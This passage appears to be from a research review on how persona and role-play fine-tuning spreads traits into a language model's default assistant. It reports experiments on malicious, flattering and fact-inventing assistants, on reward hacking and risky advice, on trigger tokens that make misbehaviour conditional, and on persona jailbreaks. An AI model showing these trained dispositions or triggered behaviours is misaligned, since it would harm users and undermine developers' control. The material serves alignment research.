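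In another version, the characters argued about ethics. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers when the elite characters had argued for that position, and in 21.1% when they had argued against it. Deference to prestigious sources could explain this result, though the researchers cite other work in which a source's credibility had little effect on a model's beliefs. Deference is a less natural explanation for the otter result. The researchers suggest that the assistant may resemble elite-university characters incidentally, because it is a technical expert on many topics, or that representing it that way may have improved its performance during post-training.

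In an experiment that compares a pirate with a tax adviser, matching their tone and helpfulness might not make them equally similar to the default assistant. Even a small detail, such as the adviser's old sweatshirt, could affect what the assistant learns.

### What kind of similarity matters

The researchers explain these results by similarity between internal states. Let L(x) be the model's internal state just after the trigger has appeared in a text x, and let B be the habit. Training teaches the model that

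L(story) → B

The model is more likely to produce B in a later conversation if L(conversation) is similar to L(story). A polite helper in a story and the assistant in a chat lead to similar states, so B carries over. A dismissive character's earlier behaviour leads to a different state, even with the same trigger.

This resembles the cosine c in the vector model, but uses internal states instead of prompts. A character's behavior seems to matter more than whether it is human or an AI. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have significantly more influence than stories about humans.

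The account doesn't specify how to calculate similarity. The assistant takes up the habits of elite-university characters, and the researchers infer from this that it resembles them, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence for the explanation. A useful test needs to measure similarity before training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training prompts were from the default persona before training, and found that prompts farther from it tended to produce narrower learning.

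The results of an experiment on preferences can't be explained by the simpler idea that the model learned a pattern of words, such as "don't" followed by "crow", because the stories never stated a preference for the model to copy. They described a helper who gave good advice about spreadsheets but whose body language suggested that they liked or disliked them. Kimi-K2.6 originally chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets and fell to 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them.

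In the rival pairs, both characters respond to the same trigger, so a rule based only on the trigger's wording would not favour the helpful one. This argument is weaker for the graded test, where the French endings and lists are themselves patterns in the text.

The researchers also cite an experiment in which helpers in stories gave subtly bad advice after being insulted. After training on 6,000 stories, including 100 of these, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and none with a polite one. The insults and the bad advice varied from story to story, so the model probably wasn't copying phrases. But some of the 16% may have come from the model giving in to an angry user. In a stricter test, where the insult had nothing to do with the earlier advice, that model's rate was near zero, and only a model trained on 2,000 such stories clearly showed the behaviour.

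The Persona Selection Model does not easily explain these findings. It treats training replies as evidence about the Assistant's character, but third-person stories about humans give no direct evidence about the Assistant, and ordinary text probably contains no established character who brings up bees whenever someone says "don't". The theory could still explain the findings if the stories teach the model about helpful people in general and the Assistant counts as one of them. That explanation also relies on resemblance, so the two theories would then make much the same predictions.

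It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary training. The stories were synthetic and very short, with little plot. Simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with general chat data. But in the base model, mixing the rival-pair stories with pretraining-like text substantially weakened the transfer.

### Training on a disposition or on wrong advice

In the stories, the model wrote about the sarcastic helper in the third person. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained two open models on replies in which the assistant itself had the disposition. GPT-5 wrote these replies to questions about health, careers and car maintenance while playing a malicious, a flattering or a fact-inventing assistant. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on replies that contained wrong advice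 but had no instruction to play a character.

Training on the malicious replies produced much stronger misalignment on unrelated questions than training on the wrong advice, which produced almost none. The wrong advice also lowered MMLU scores, while the malicious replies barely changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a disposition rather than simply generalising from errors.

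The characters' distinctive language could also explain the results, because the two kinds of training data differed in wording as well as disposition. In the published examples, the malicious assistant gloats over a user's sore ankle and the flattering one calls the question brilliant. Training on replies with the same harmful intent but in plain, professional prose would help separate the effects of wording and disposition, much as the saboteur did in the stories.

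The scoring probably widened the gap. The judge counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or endorsed something illegal or plainly unethical. Open gloating easily meets that standard, but quietly bad advice may not. Vetter and colleagues used a different grader and different models, and found far more misalignment after training on subtly harmful advice.

Another, simpler explanation for the MMLU result is that malicious replies like the sample may teach few false facts, since the sample still names plausible causes for the sore ankle. By contrast, Maiya and colleagues' misaligned persona, which learned to mislead, did lower Llama's MMLU score.

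Whatever the cause, the theatrical language didn't keep the malicious character separate from the default assistant. The published examples contain only a user's question and the reply, with no role prompt to mark when the character should appear. The result fits the prediction that distinctive replies change the default assistant more when nothing in the prompt explains them.

### The writer and the role

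Persona data usually come from one model playing a part, so the replies may reflect both the part and the model that wrote them. An experiment in 2026 separated the two by having models imitate each other. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 answers imitating each of the other two. In one version the prompt named the model to imitate, and in the other it gave three anonymous examples of that model's answers. Each of three student models was then trained on each set of answers, for 36 combinations in all, and asked which model it was.

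The students wrote more like the imitated model, but they were not measurably more likely to claim to belong to its family. A classifier trained to tell the three writers apart scored the students' answers about 11 percentage points closer to the imitated model than after training on the writer's ordinary answers. Claims to belong to the writer's model family remained 17.7 points above the level for students trained on human answers, while claims to belong to the imitated family rose by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

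One possible reason is that the imitation was incomplete. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the classifier still attributed the student's writing more to the actual writer than to the imitated model. But even when anonymous examples made the writers' imitations much closer than naming the model did, the students didn't claim the imitated identity more often.

The one clear exception was DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude. The balance of its identity claims moved towards Claude by 28 points with the named prompt and 16 with the examples. Most combinations had only one training run, so the size of this shift is uncertain. An earlier experiment also suggests that style affects identity transfer in some students. Rewriting the teacher's answers in "caveman" language removed almost all of the transfer in two of three students, but not in DeepSeek.

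Asking a model its name is a narrow test that may reveal little about how it behaves, but the experiment does show that a student can learn a role's manner without adopting its identity. If GPT-5 writes the training replies for a pirate captain, a student could learn some of GPT-5's own habits along with the captain's dialect. Those habits might appear in the default assistant however unusual the captain's language was. The comparison between the pirate and the tax adviser would be fairer if the same model wrote both characters' replies.

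## Experiments and a deployed case on distinctive wording itself

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would train the same trait into a pirate or Shakespearean villain and into a tax adviser, then compare the leakage. In the nearest experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the same traits under odd and professional role prompts. They varied the role prompt but not the replies, and their odd characters differ from the professionals in more than vocabulary.

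### A homunculus and a secretary

Zhao and colleagues studied four traits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum, and reward hacking. For each trait, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B and of Llama-3.1-8B under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 models. Some prompts describe a secretary, a journalist, a merchant or a counsellor. Others describe an angel, an echo of extinct societies or a homunculus "born from alchemical arts". The rest include "You are a helpful assistant", a few task instructions and a string of random tokens.

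Each trait's training replies were the same under every prompt. For the goblin trait, Qwen3-4B wrote the replies as a nerdy, playful mentor instructed to include a goblin every time. A model trained under the secretary's prompt therefore learned the mentor's voice, not a secretary's. This makes the comparison cleaner than one using natural persona data, where the prompt and the replies change together.

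The paper measures narrowness as the trait's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Narrowness correlated with the training prompt's distance from the default persona, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for part of the trend.

How well a trained behavior stays confined to its training prompt can vary greatly with the prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. In a separate set of runs, averaged over three other training prompts, it mentioned them in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. If goblins were almost absent before training, the specificity index S is about 0.3 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.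 Reward hacking spread more to other prompts. After training under the helpful-assistant prompt, its rate was 69.0% under that prompt and 69.5% under others. In the runs with three other prompts, it was 78.0% under the training prompt and 27.0% under others.

This supports the idea that a persona far from the default keeps its traits better, but it is weaker evidence about language. The correlations pool all 15 prompts, so they don't separate the odd characters from the professional ones. None of the role prompts is in dialect, and the homunculus prompt is standard English with a few rare words. The odd and professional prompts also differ accidentally in phrasing, because three of the four professional prompts open with "Please be a" and none of the odd ones does.

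### Rare text that describes nobody

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the effect of rare wording from that of an unusual character. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with one fixed system message per run, then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned under the training message and, on average, under five other prompts. The values of S assume that the model gave almost no misaligned answers before training.

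| System message in training | Misaligned under that message | Misaligned under other prompts | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-digit session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 0.15 |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 0.19 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 0.34 |
| "You are a homunculus", with a short description | 67.0% | 27.7% | 0.59 |

The deployment code, x7k2qm9v, is rarer than any pirate phrase, yet most of the misalignment spread to prompts without it. The homunculus persona confined the trait much better, but still far from completely. Rarity alone seems to do little to confine a trait, at least when the rare text is a single string in an otherwise ordinary sentence. A run with the secretary's prompt would have shown whether the homunculus did better because he is strange or because any role works better than a code.

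Unequal learning under the four messages could distort this comparison. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the rate of a trained behaviour outside the training domain closely tracks its rate inside that domain. After a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the two rates fall roughly on a straight line, which is the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along this line, so a behaviour that spreads less outside the domain has usually been learned less strongly.

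Those results concern spread between subjects, while the table concerns spread between prompts. If the same rule applied to prompts, the homunculus should have leaked most, since the model misbehaved most often under his prompt. Instead he leaked least, which weak learning can't explain.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how a model responded to a prompt without changing the prompt's words. The prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". They first trained the model to continue web text under this prompt exactly as it would under its default one, which almost removed the measured distance between the two prompts. They then trained three of the traits under the mentor prompt, as before.

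Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1 for reward hacking, and from 26.0 to 5.6 for confirming wrong answers. The words "unapologetically nerdy" still appeared at the start of every training example, but they no longer kept these traits narrow. Odd wording therefore seems to help only to the extent that it puts the model in a different state. The goblin habit was an exception, since its narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Perhaps a simple verbal habit can become tied to the text of a prompt even when the persona behind it has almost disappeared.

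The smaller changes in this experiment should be interpreted cautiously. As a control, the researchers aligned two unrelated prompts with each other, which should not have affected the mentor. The control still changed narrowness by 9.1 points for wrong answers and 7.5 points for reward hacking.

### An invented word with a taught meaning

An invented word is as distinctive as wording can be, but it suggests no character until someone gives it one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token (here called the quarantine token) to a model's vocabulary and tried to make it mark off a context for bad behaviour. They reasoned that the token would mean nothing to the model at first, so it could not work as an inoculation prompt until the model had learned its meaning.

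They taught the meaning during midtraining, a stage between a model's original training and its post-training. Other language models wrote several hundred thousand documents in which an AI misbehaves in "quarantine token mode". Many are transcripts with a researcher's commentary, which attributes the behaviour to the mode and explains that the AI acts normally elsewhere. In one document, the AI tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to try ibuprofen and ice. The ordinary English word "quarantine" was banned from the documents. The training loss also skipped the token itself, so the model learned to respond to it but not to write it.

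O'Brien and colleagues trained their main model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, on about 300 million tokens of these documents and the same amount of older text, then on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial or sports advice. Each conversation began with one of 64 system prompts that had only the token in common.

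Without the token at test time, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and averaged 17% on six broader tests of misalignment. A matching model without the special midtraining scored 49% and 41%. Adding the token brought the bad behaviour back to roughly the level of a model that had never learned the token's meaning. The midtraining had therefore made the behaviour partly dependent on the token but had not removed it.

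In another comparison, one model was fine-tuned with the same 64 system prompts, including the odd string, but without any midtraining to explain the string. It was no less misaligned than a model fine-tuned with no system prompt. The string was just as conspicuous with or without midtraining, so its strangeness did not confine the misalignment.

The token's meaning also mattered, but even harmless meanings had some effect. In some versions, the documents described an AI that relates every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge when the token is present. In another, they described an AI whose behaviour the token does not change. On average, these harmless versions reduced risky advice by 9 points and broader misalignment by 13, compared with about 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. So a large part of the effect on broader misalignment did not depend on linking the token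 with harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may have tied the behaviour to shared features of the training context, which would be conditionalization.

### Why the boundary leaks

O'Brien and colleagues call the boundary leaky because related English words weaken it. Without using the token, they told the model in system prompts that it was in sandbox, simulation or quarantine mode.

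| System prompt at test | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were 0% or 2% for all four prompts, so the cues alone were harmless. The word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to the level of the model without midtraining, although no document had used it as an ordinary word. The three cues also share the phrase "in … mode", which the documents use constantly. A prompt with a neutral word, such as "in holiday mode", would show how much of the rise comes from the phrase.

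Further tests used models trained by reinforcement learning, with a judge model rewarding dangerous advice. When the system prompt said that the assistant was *not* in quarantine token mode, one of the three trained models still misbehaved on both advice questions and general questions. Another kept giving risky advice but was less misaligned on general questions, and the third misbehaved less on both. A model that handled the negation correctly would have behaved well throughout, but none did. Of three English synonyms, only "quarantine" came close to the effect of the token.

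The model seems to have learned a loose association with the token and a few related ideas. It responded to the word "quarantine" and disregarded "not", so the boundary wasn't based purely on the token or on the meaning of the sentence. A pirate prompt could fail in the same way, because "Don't talk like a pirate captain" contains most of the cues that the training linked with flattery. The sarcasm, French and lists test in *Story Imprinting* is consistent with this, since adding a character's features one by one gradually brought back that character's habit.

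In one environment, formatting rules also became an unintended cue for misalignment. Each question asked for advice and set fussy formatting rules, such as ending every sentence with the word "conference". The reward depended on both how dangerous the advice was and how well the response followed the rules. After training, adding such rules to a test question raised misalignment even without the token. Models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt barely showed this effect.

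Overall, the invented word had no clear advantage over that ordinary prompt. The prompt used 64 paraphrases to tell the model in plain English that it deliberately gave harmful advice. In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt reduced risky advice more than the invented word did and reduced broader misalignment about as much. The invented word's effect also depended heavily on the set-up. It did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice. With 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million, misalignment went up again.

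### Shakespearean replies under a marked prompt

In the same experiments, O'Brien and colleagues also tested distinctive wording in the replies. They made four more versions of the risky-advice data by rewriting the assistant's replies in German, capitals, rhyme or Shakespearean English, keeping the advice and the users' questions the same. In the Shakespearean version, a tip to buy obscure cryptocurrencies became "Thou shouldst consider investing in cryptocurrency".

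All four styles spread to conversations without the token, to different degrees, and adding the token increased them only a little. The token controlled the harmful advice much more strongly than the manner of speaking. This was intended, because the midtraining documents linked the token with misconduct and not with old-fashioned English. The 64 prompts also varied, so the model had little fixed text besides the token to associate with a style. Even so, the default assistant clearly picked up theatrical language from training data in which a prompt marked every example.

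Without a marker, unusual wording can change more than the style of the replies. The model trained on archaic bird names, for example, took on a 19th-century persona. The Shakespearean data differ because the system prompt gave another possible reason for the unusual replies, but this did not stop the style from spreading.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The best-documented case outside a research experiment is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor who uses language to undercut pretension, and the published part contains no request for goblins or any other creature.

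After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which looked minor at the time. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Nerdy produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

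To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This explained why the words appeared under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they also appeared without it, since the reward applied only under that prompt.

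OpenAI then tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

The same proportional increase can be a very different increase in percentage points. Suppose goblin mentions rise tenfold in both conditions, from 1% to 10% of replies under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The increase is 9 percentage points with the prompt and 0.09 without it, so S is 0.99 and the trait looks almost perfectly confined. On the logit scale of the vector model, the increases are 2.40 and 2.30, so the similarity c is 0.96, close to full transfer. These rates are invented, but they show how the goblins could be concentrated in one persona and still spread freely. The concentration may come largely from a prompt that already invited whimsical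 language, with little contribution from any barrier between the personas.

Training on the model's own outputs probably made the spread worse. Outputs from reinforcement learning can become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when the Nerdy personality was off.

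This is an observational account by the company that made the model, and many things changed between releases. Still, the comparison with and without the prompt during training is more informative than the figures from users' conversations, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask different questions from other users.

Zhao and colleagues designed their goblin trait with this case in mind, and their mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's prompt. In their small experiment, the trait stayed mostly within the mentor persona, with a narrowness of 61.9 points, whereas in OpenAI's models it spread. The training was very different. Zhao and colleagues did one run on fixed replies under one fixed prompt, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a commercial model with many prompts and a long history.

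Another of their experiments suggests why training history matters. They trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then trained it to do so again under another prompt. After the first round, it mentioned goblins in 40.2% of replies under the prompt it would train on next and 46.4% under others. After the second, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%. The second round added 32.6 points under its own prompt and 21.6 under others, so S for that round was about 0.34, compared with about 0.99 without the first round. If a model's ordinary training data already included goblins, later Nerdy training could have spread them much further than it would have otherwise.

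### Marked and unmarked wording

The cases differ in where the unusual wording sat and in whether a prompt marked it during training.

| Case | Place of the unusual wording | Prompt in training | Result without that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homunculus | Role prompt | Describes the character | Misalignment fell from 67.0% to 27.7% |
| Random deployment code | System prompt | Contains the code | Misalignment fell only from 60.7% to 49.3% |
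| Quarantine token with a taught meaning | System prompt | Contains the token | Risky advice at 21%, against 49% without midtraining |
| The same string with no taught meaning | System prompt | Contains the string | No reduction in misalignment |
| Shakespearean English | Replies | Contains the quarantine token | The style spread |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Replies | Describes the Nerdy personality | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion |
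| Archaic bird names | Replies | No role to explain them | The default took on a 19th-century persona |

The upper half of the table only partly supports the idea that unusual wording in a prompt confines a trait while unmarked wording in the replies spreads it. Unusual wording in the prompt helped when it described a character or had a meaning the model had learned, but did little or nothing when it was merely strange. Ordinary wording can help too, as the plain inoculation prompt did. Some irrelevant prompts also gave protection, so even a strong result for the homunculus need not be due to its alchemical language.

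The lower half suggests that wording in the replies can spread whether or not a prompt marks it. But in all three cases, the trait under study was the wording itself or included it, so these cases don't show whether flattery learned in dialect spreads less than flattery learned in plain English. If the default assistant picked up "thou" but no bad advice, that would support the claim about distinctive language, while picking up both would be evidence against it.

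The five versions of the risky-advice data could come close to answering this, since they give the same bad advice in different styles. O'Brien and colleagues used them mainly to show that style and misalignment can occur separately, and their headline misalignment rates average over all five. One could test whether the archaic language confined any of the harm to archaic replies by comparing models trained on the plain and Shakespearean versions, provided the models had no special midtraining and gave equally bad advice under the training prompt.

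## Evidence from inside the model

Behavioural tests can show that a trait has leaked from a pirate persona to the default assistant, but not whether the same internal activity produces it in both. Researchers can measure that activity in open models, and in some experiments they have changed it to see the effect.

### From average activity to a direction

As a model processes each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. To find a direction for a trait, researchers collect some replies that show the trait and others that don't, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

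v = (average with the trait) − (average without the trait)

The position of a new activation h along this direction is

position = (h − average without the trait) · v / (v · v)

The result is 0 for an activation that matches the average without the trait and 1 for one that matches the average with it.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that rose with flattery and one that rose with dialect. (Real activations have thousands, and few have such clear meanings.) If the default assistant's replies average (1, 1) and a flattering pirate's average (4, 5), then v is (3, 4). A reply at (4, 1), which flatters in plain English, has a position of 9/25, or 0.36. A reply at (1, 5), which uses dialect but doesn't flatter, has a position of 16/25, or 0.64. This direction would detect leaked flattery poorly, because dialect affects the position more than flattery does. Comparing the flattering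 pirate with a pirate who doesn't flatter gives (3, 0) instead, so dialect no longer affects the position.

If steering, which adds a multiple of v to the activations, makes the trait stronger, the direction influences behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

### Which roles are close to the assistant

Lu and colleagues computed average activations for their 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The questions were meant to bring out character, for example by asking how the model views people who take credit for others' work. After a judge model removed replies in which the model didn't take on the role, the researchers looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

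The roles fell in almost the same order along the main direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from one end of this direction, but much closer to the middle on the next nine. The table lists the five most extreme roles at each end of the main direction.

| Model | Assistant's end | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
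| Qwen 3 32B | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

Professional roles are therefore near the assistant, and many theatrical ones are far from it. Disposition must contribute to this distance along with unusual language. When the researchers compared each role directly with the default assistant, Llama's least similar roles were the procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist and zealot, and a hoarder has no dialect. The pirate was among the five least similar roles only in Qwen.

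Even distant roles may share a lot with the assistant. The directions that separate roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the replies. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found more specific overlap using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features. Features that bring out the assistant's typical traits were active in 82% of samples on average when the model answered as the assistant, and in 57% when it played other characters. Every character had at least one such feature that was active in nearly all its samples. Training a pirate persona could change the assistant through features like these, even if the pirate talks very differently from the assistant.

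### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation across all roles the model fully played. Steering along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen was prompted to play an economist and a user asked where it came from, it said a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

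Under many professional role prompts, then, the model still speaks as the assistant and draws on the profession's knowledge. Training it on an economist's replies may therefore train the assistant directly. This would explain why professional personas leak more, but the steering experiments can't confirm it because they involved no training.

Distance from the assistant persona is linked to theatrical language. Strong steering away from the assistant made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, even in roles such as a statistician. In ordinary conversations, requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved the models away from the assistant persona.

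Conversations about coding stayed near the assistant end, while those about emotional problems or the model's own nature drifted away from it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position changed from the previous reply. If a trait has become tied to an internal state far from the assistant, it might therefore appear in an emotional conversation that never mentions pirates. Tests that use only short, practical questions would miss this leakage.

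To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position along it. If τ is 5 and an activation falls from its usual 5 to 2, capping adds 3 along the axis, but it leaves an activation at 6 unchanged. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best using the same tests, so this result may be somewhat optimistic.

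A position on the axis shows how far the model has moved from the assistant, but not which persona it has adopted. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

### Predicting traits from training data

Anthropic's research post *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the same subtraction to individual traits. It focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts) in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Opposing prompts elicited each trait and its absence, and the difference in the model's average activity between the two was the trait's persona vector. The vector was active before a reply began, so its activity could be used to predict how the model would behave.

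After fine-tuning, how much a model showed a trait correlated strongly with how far its activity had moved along the trait's vector. This also held for unintended changes, such as when training on maths answers with mistakes made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination.

The researchers could also estimate these changes before training:

projection difference = average of (position of the training reply − position of the model's own reply)

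A large difference means that the data would push the model towards the trait. These differences predicted well which traits each dataset would produce. In real user conversations, training on the highest-scoring samples also increased the traits, even after another language model had removed samples that openly showed the traits. Some samples with high sycophancy scores involved romantic or sexual role-play. Role-play data can therefore teach a trait that a reader would not notice in it.

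A similar calculation could help predict how much flattery a model learns from training on a pirate persona. It would compare the flattery in the training data with that in replies the model writes itself under the pirate's role prompt. The difference would show how much flattery the data adds to what the prompt already elicits. But the calculation would not predict whether the model flatters users only when playing the pirate.

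### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

Anthropic also tried to prevent unwanted changes with preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards:

h̃ = h + εv

The coefficient ε sets the steering strength. Anthropic explains that the vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. The method preserved good behaviour with little or no loss of general knowledge. Steering against the trait after training also worked, but it made the models less capable.

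This explanation is close to the usual account of inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods in their experiment with evil replies. They set the strength of each method so that the model learned a harmless habit, writing in capitals, about as much under one as under the other. They also measured the cosine between the training signal and the evil vector, which is positive when training pushes the model's activity towards evil.

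| Added during training | Loss per token before training | Cosine with the evil vector | Evil score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | +0.012 | 92 |
| Prompts that ask for evil | 3.36 | +0.002 | 32 |
| The evil vector, at ε = 2 | 3.97 | −0.021 | 33 |

The two methods gave almost the same protection, but the prompts lowered the loss, while the vector raised it about as much as a random vector of the same length did. The evil vector reduced the loss only at strengths of up to 1, but protection kept improving at much higher strengths, as the evil score fell from 63 at a strength of 1 to 33 at 2 and 3 at 9.

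A strong vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, so training pushes back against it. Calculus connects this push to the loss:

dL/dε = Σ ∇L · v

The sum runs over all tokens where the researchers add the vector, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at each of those tokens. As the steering strength increases, the loss falls until the total push changes direction, and then rises. Anthropic's explanation therefore fits weak steering, but strong steering also trains the model away from the trait.

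This difference mattered when the model was already evil. After more training on evil replies, a model with preventative steering scored 61 points lower than one without it. A set of three inoculation prompts lowered the score by less than 1 point. In a milder case, single fixed prompts lowered it by about 5 points on average.

Grant and colleagues also changed the training signal directly. When they forced its component along the evil vector to point away from evil, the model scored 0.5 after one pass through the evil data, compared with 90 normally. Forcing the component towards evil gave a score of 98 even on ordinary data. Deleting the component barely affects an undefended model. With preventative steering, deleting it raised the score from 24 to 43, which means the protection was weakened but not eliminated.

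The push along the vector can control the trait, but it doesn't fully explain either method. The size of the push didn't predict how well a method worked across traits and models. For instance, steering moved the signal strongly away from hallucination but reduced the hallucination score only from 99 to 86. Inoculation prompts change the training signal in many directions, and it isn't known which matter. The average loss also doesn't show what happens on the few tokens that express the trait.

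### Pirate speech as a trained trait

Grant and colleagues tested seven traits, including pirate speech. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 4,680 ordinary questions as a pirate, then trained the model on the answers without the pirate prompt. The model's score for pirate speech under the default prompt rose from 0 to 88. At the start of training, training pushed the model along the trait's vector more strongly for pirate speech than for any of the other six traits. This agrees with the prediction that unusual replies change the default assistant quickly when no role prompt explains them.

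Adding pirate prompts during training kept the score at 0 when the researchers later tested the model without them. This is unsurprising, because the prompts asked for pirate speech. A second version of the data is more informative because its replies were also in capitals, which the prompts never mentioned.

Without any protection, 86% of the letters in the model's later replies were capitals. When each training example had one of five pirate prompts, that fell to 3%, about the level of normal writing. With five evil prompts and evil replies in capitals, the share was 82%. The pirate prompts thus kept an unrelated habit out of the default assistant, which the evil prompts mostly failed to do.

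This is some of the most favourable evidence for the claim about pirates, but it has several weaknesses. The tests left out the pirate prompts, so we can't tell whether the model learned to use capitals as a pirate or hardly learned to use them at all. A single evil prompt also reduced capitals to about 2%, so the effect doesn't require a distinctive dialect. The training loss included both the prompts and the replies, and Grant and colleagues found that this can make inoculation suppress accompanying habits more strongly.

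Preventative steering with the pirate vector reduced capitals to 2%, even though the training prompts contained no pirate language. Pirate words in the prompt were therefore unnecessary if the model's internal state was already that of a pirate. The replies were in dialect in both cases, so their dialect may still have contributed to the reduction.

### How fine-tuning affects other characters

Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's internal representations of a whole set of characters. A 2026 experiment measured role vectors before and after narrow fine-tuning in several families of open models, most of which became broadly misaligned. Most of the change was a single shift shared by all the roles. The same kind of shift appeared in a control model that stayed aligned, so the shift alone doesn't indicate misalignment.

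The assistant often moved more than the other roles did. The experiment measured this as

excess movement = assistant's movement along the old axis − median movement of all roles

Within each family, models whose assistant had moved further away than the other roles gave more misaligned answers. The role vector for the default state, when no character was requested, showed the same pattern. Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful statistical test. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen models but not in Llama.

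These models had learned to write insecure code or give bad advice as the assistant, so it makes sense that the assistant's vector moved most. Repeating the measurements after training with a pirate's role prompt would better test whether the learning is specific to the trained persona. If it is, the pirate's vector should move while the default assistant's stays roughly in place.

Fine-tuning can also make characters less consistent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente asked four large models to answer a moral-values questionnaire while playing different characters. Training on insecure code reduced the models' consistency within each character by 65% on average, while training on secure code reduced it by less.

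Differences between the characters grew by 55% on average after training on insecure code, so the characters didn't simply merge. Training on secure code left the differences almost unchanged. Costa and Vicente interpret the increase as a loss of control over how the model distinguishes characters. Some of the increase could also be noise, because less consistent answers make the averages for different characters vary more. This evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show what changed inside the models.

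The damage may be partly reversible. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples, but that result concerns alignment, not the model's ability to keep other characters consistent.

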